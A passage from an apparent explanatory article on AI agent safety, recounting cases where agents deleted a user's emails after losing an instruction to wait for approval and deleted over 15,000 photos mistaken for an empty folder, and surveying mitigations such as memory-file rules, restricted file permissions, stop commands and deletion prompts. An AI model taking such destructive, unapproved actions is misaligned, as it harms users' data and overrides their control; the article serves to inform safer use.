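A preview is useless if the agent loses the instruction to wait for an answer. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote itself a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. It stored the rule in a memory file, which, according to Tom's Hardware, survives compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. This is an improvement, but the agent still has to follow the rule. If the computer's own settings don't let the agent delete emails, it can't delete them even if it loses the rule. Cross recommends using those settings to let an agent change only the files that its task requires.

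Stopping an agent should be equally dependable. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, triggered by sending only the word "stop". None of her three messages was just that word, and someone watching her inbox disappear is unlikely to remember the exact wording. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that other companies are now working on the agent's safety, and lists Yue's case among the embarrassments that had dampened enthusiasm for it.

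After his own scare, Davidov advised against letting Cowork touch "anything that is hard to repair". Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* is similar but less sweeping, suggesting a dedicated working folder, backups of important files, and manual approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases. It also warns against scheduling such actions to run while nobody is watching. Users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, though Anthropic doesn't expect them to check every command.

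Cowork now requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, even when the user has turned off all other approvals. The wording of that request matters. Davidov's agent had mistaken the photo folder for an empty one, so if it had written the request itself, it would have asked to delete an empty folder, and he would probably have agreed. A prompt with a file count would have shown him that the folder held more than 15,000 photos.

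The protection also may not apply when Claude deletes an email by clicking the bin icon in a mail program. Anthropic says that when Claude operates a computer by clicking and typing on the screen, it works without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.
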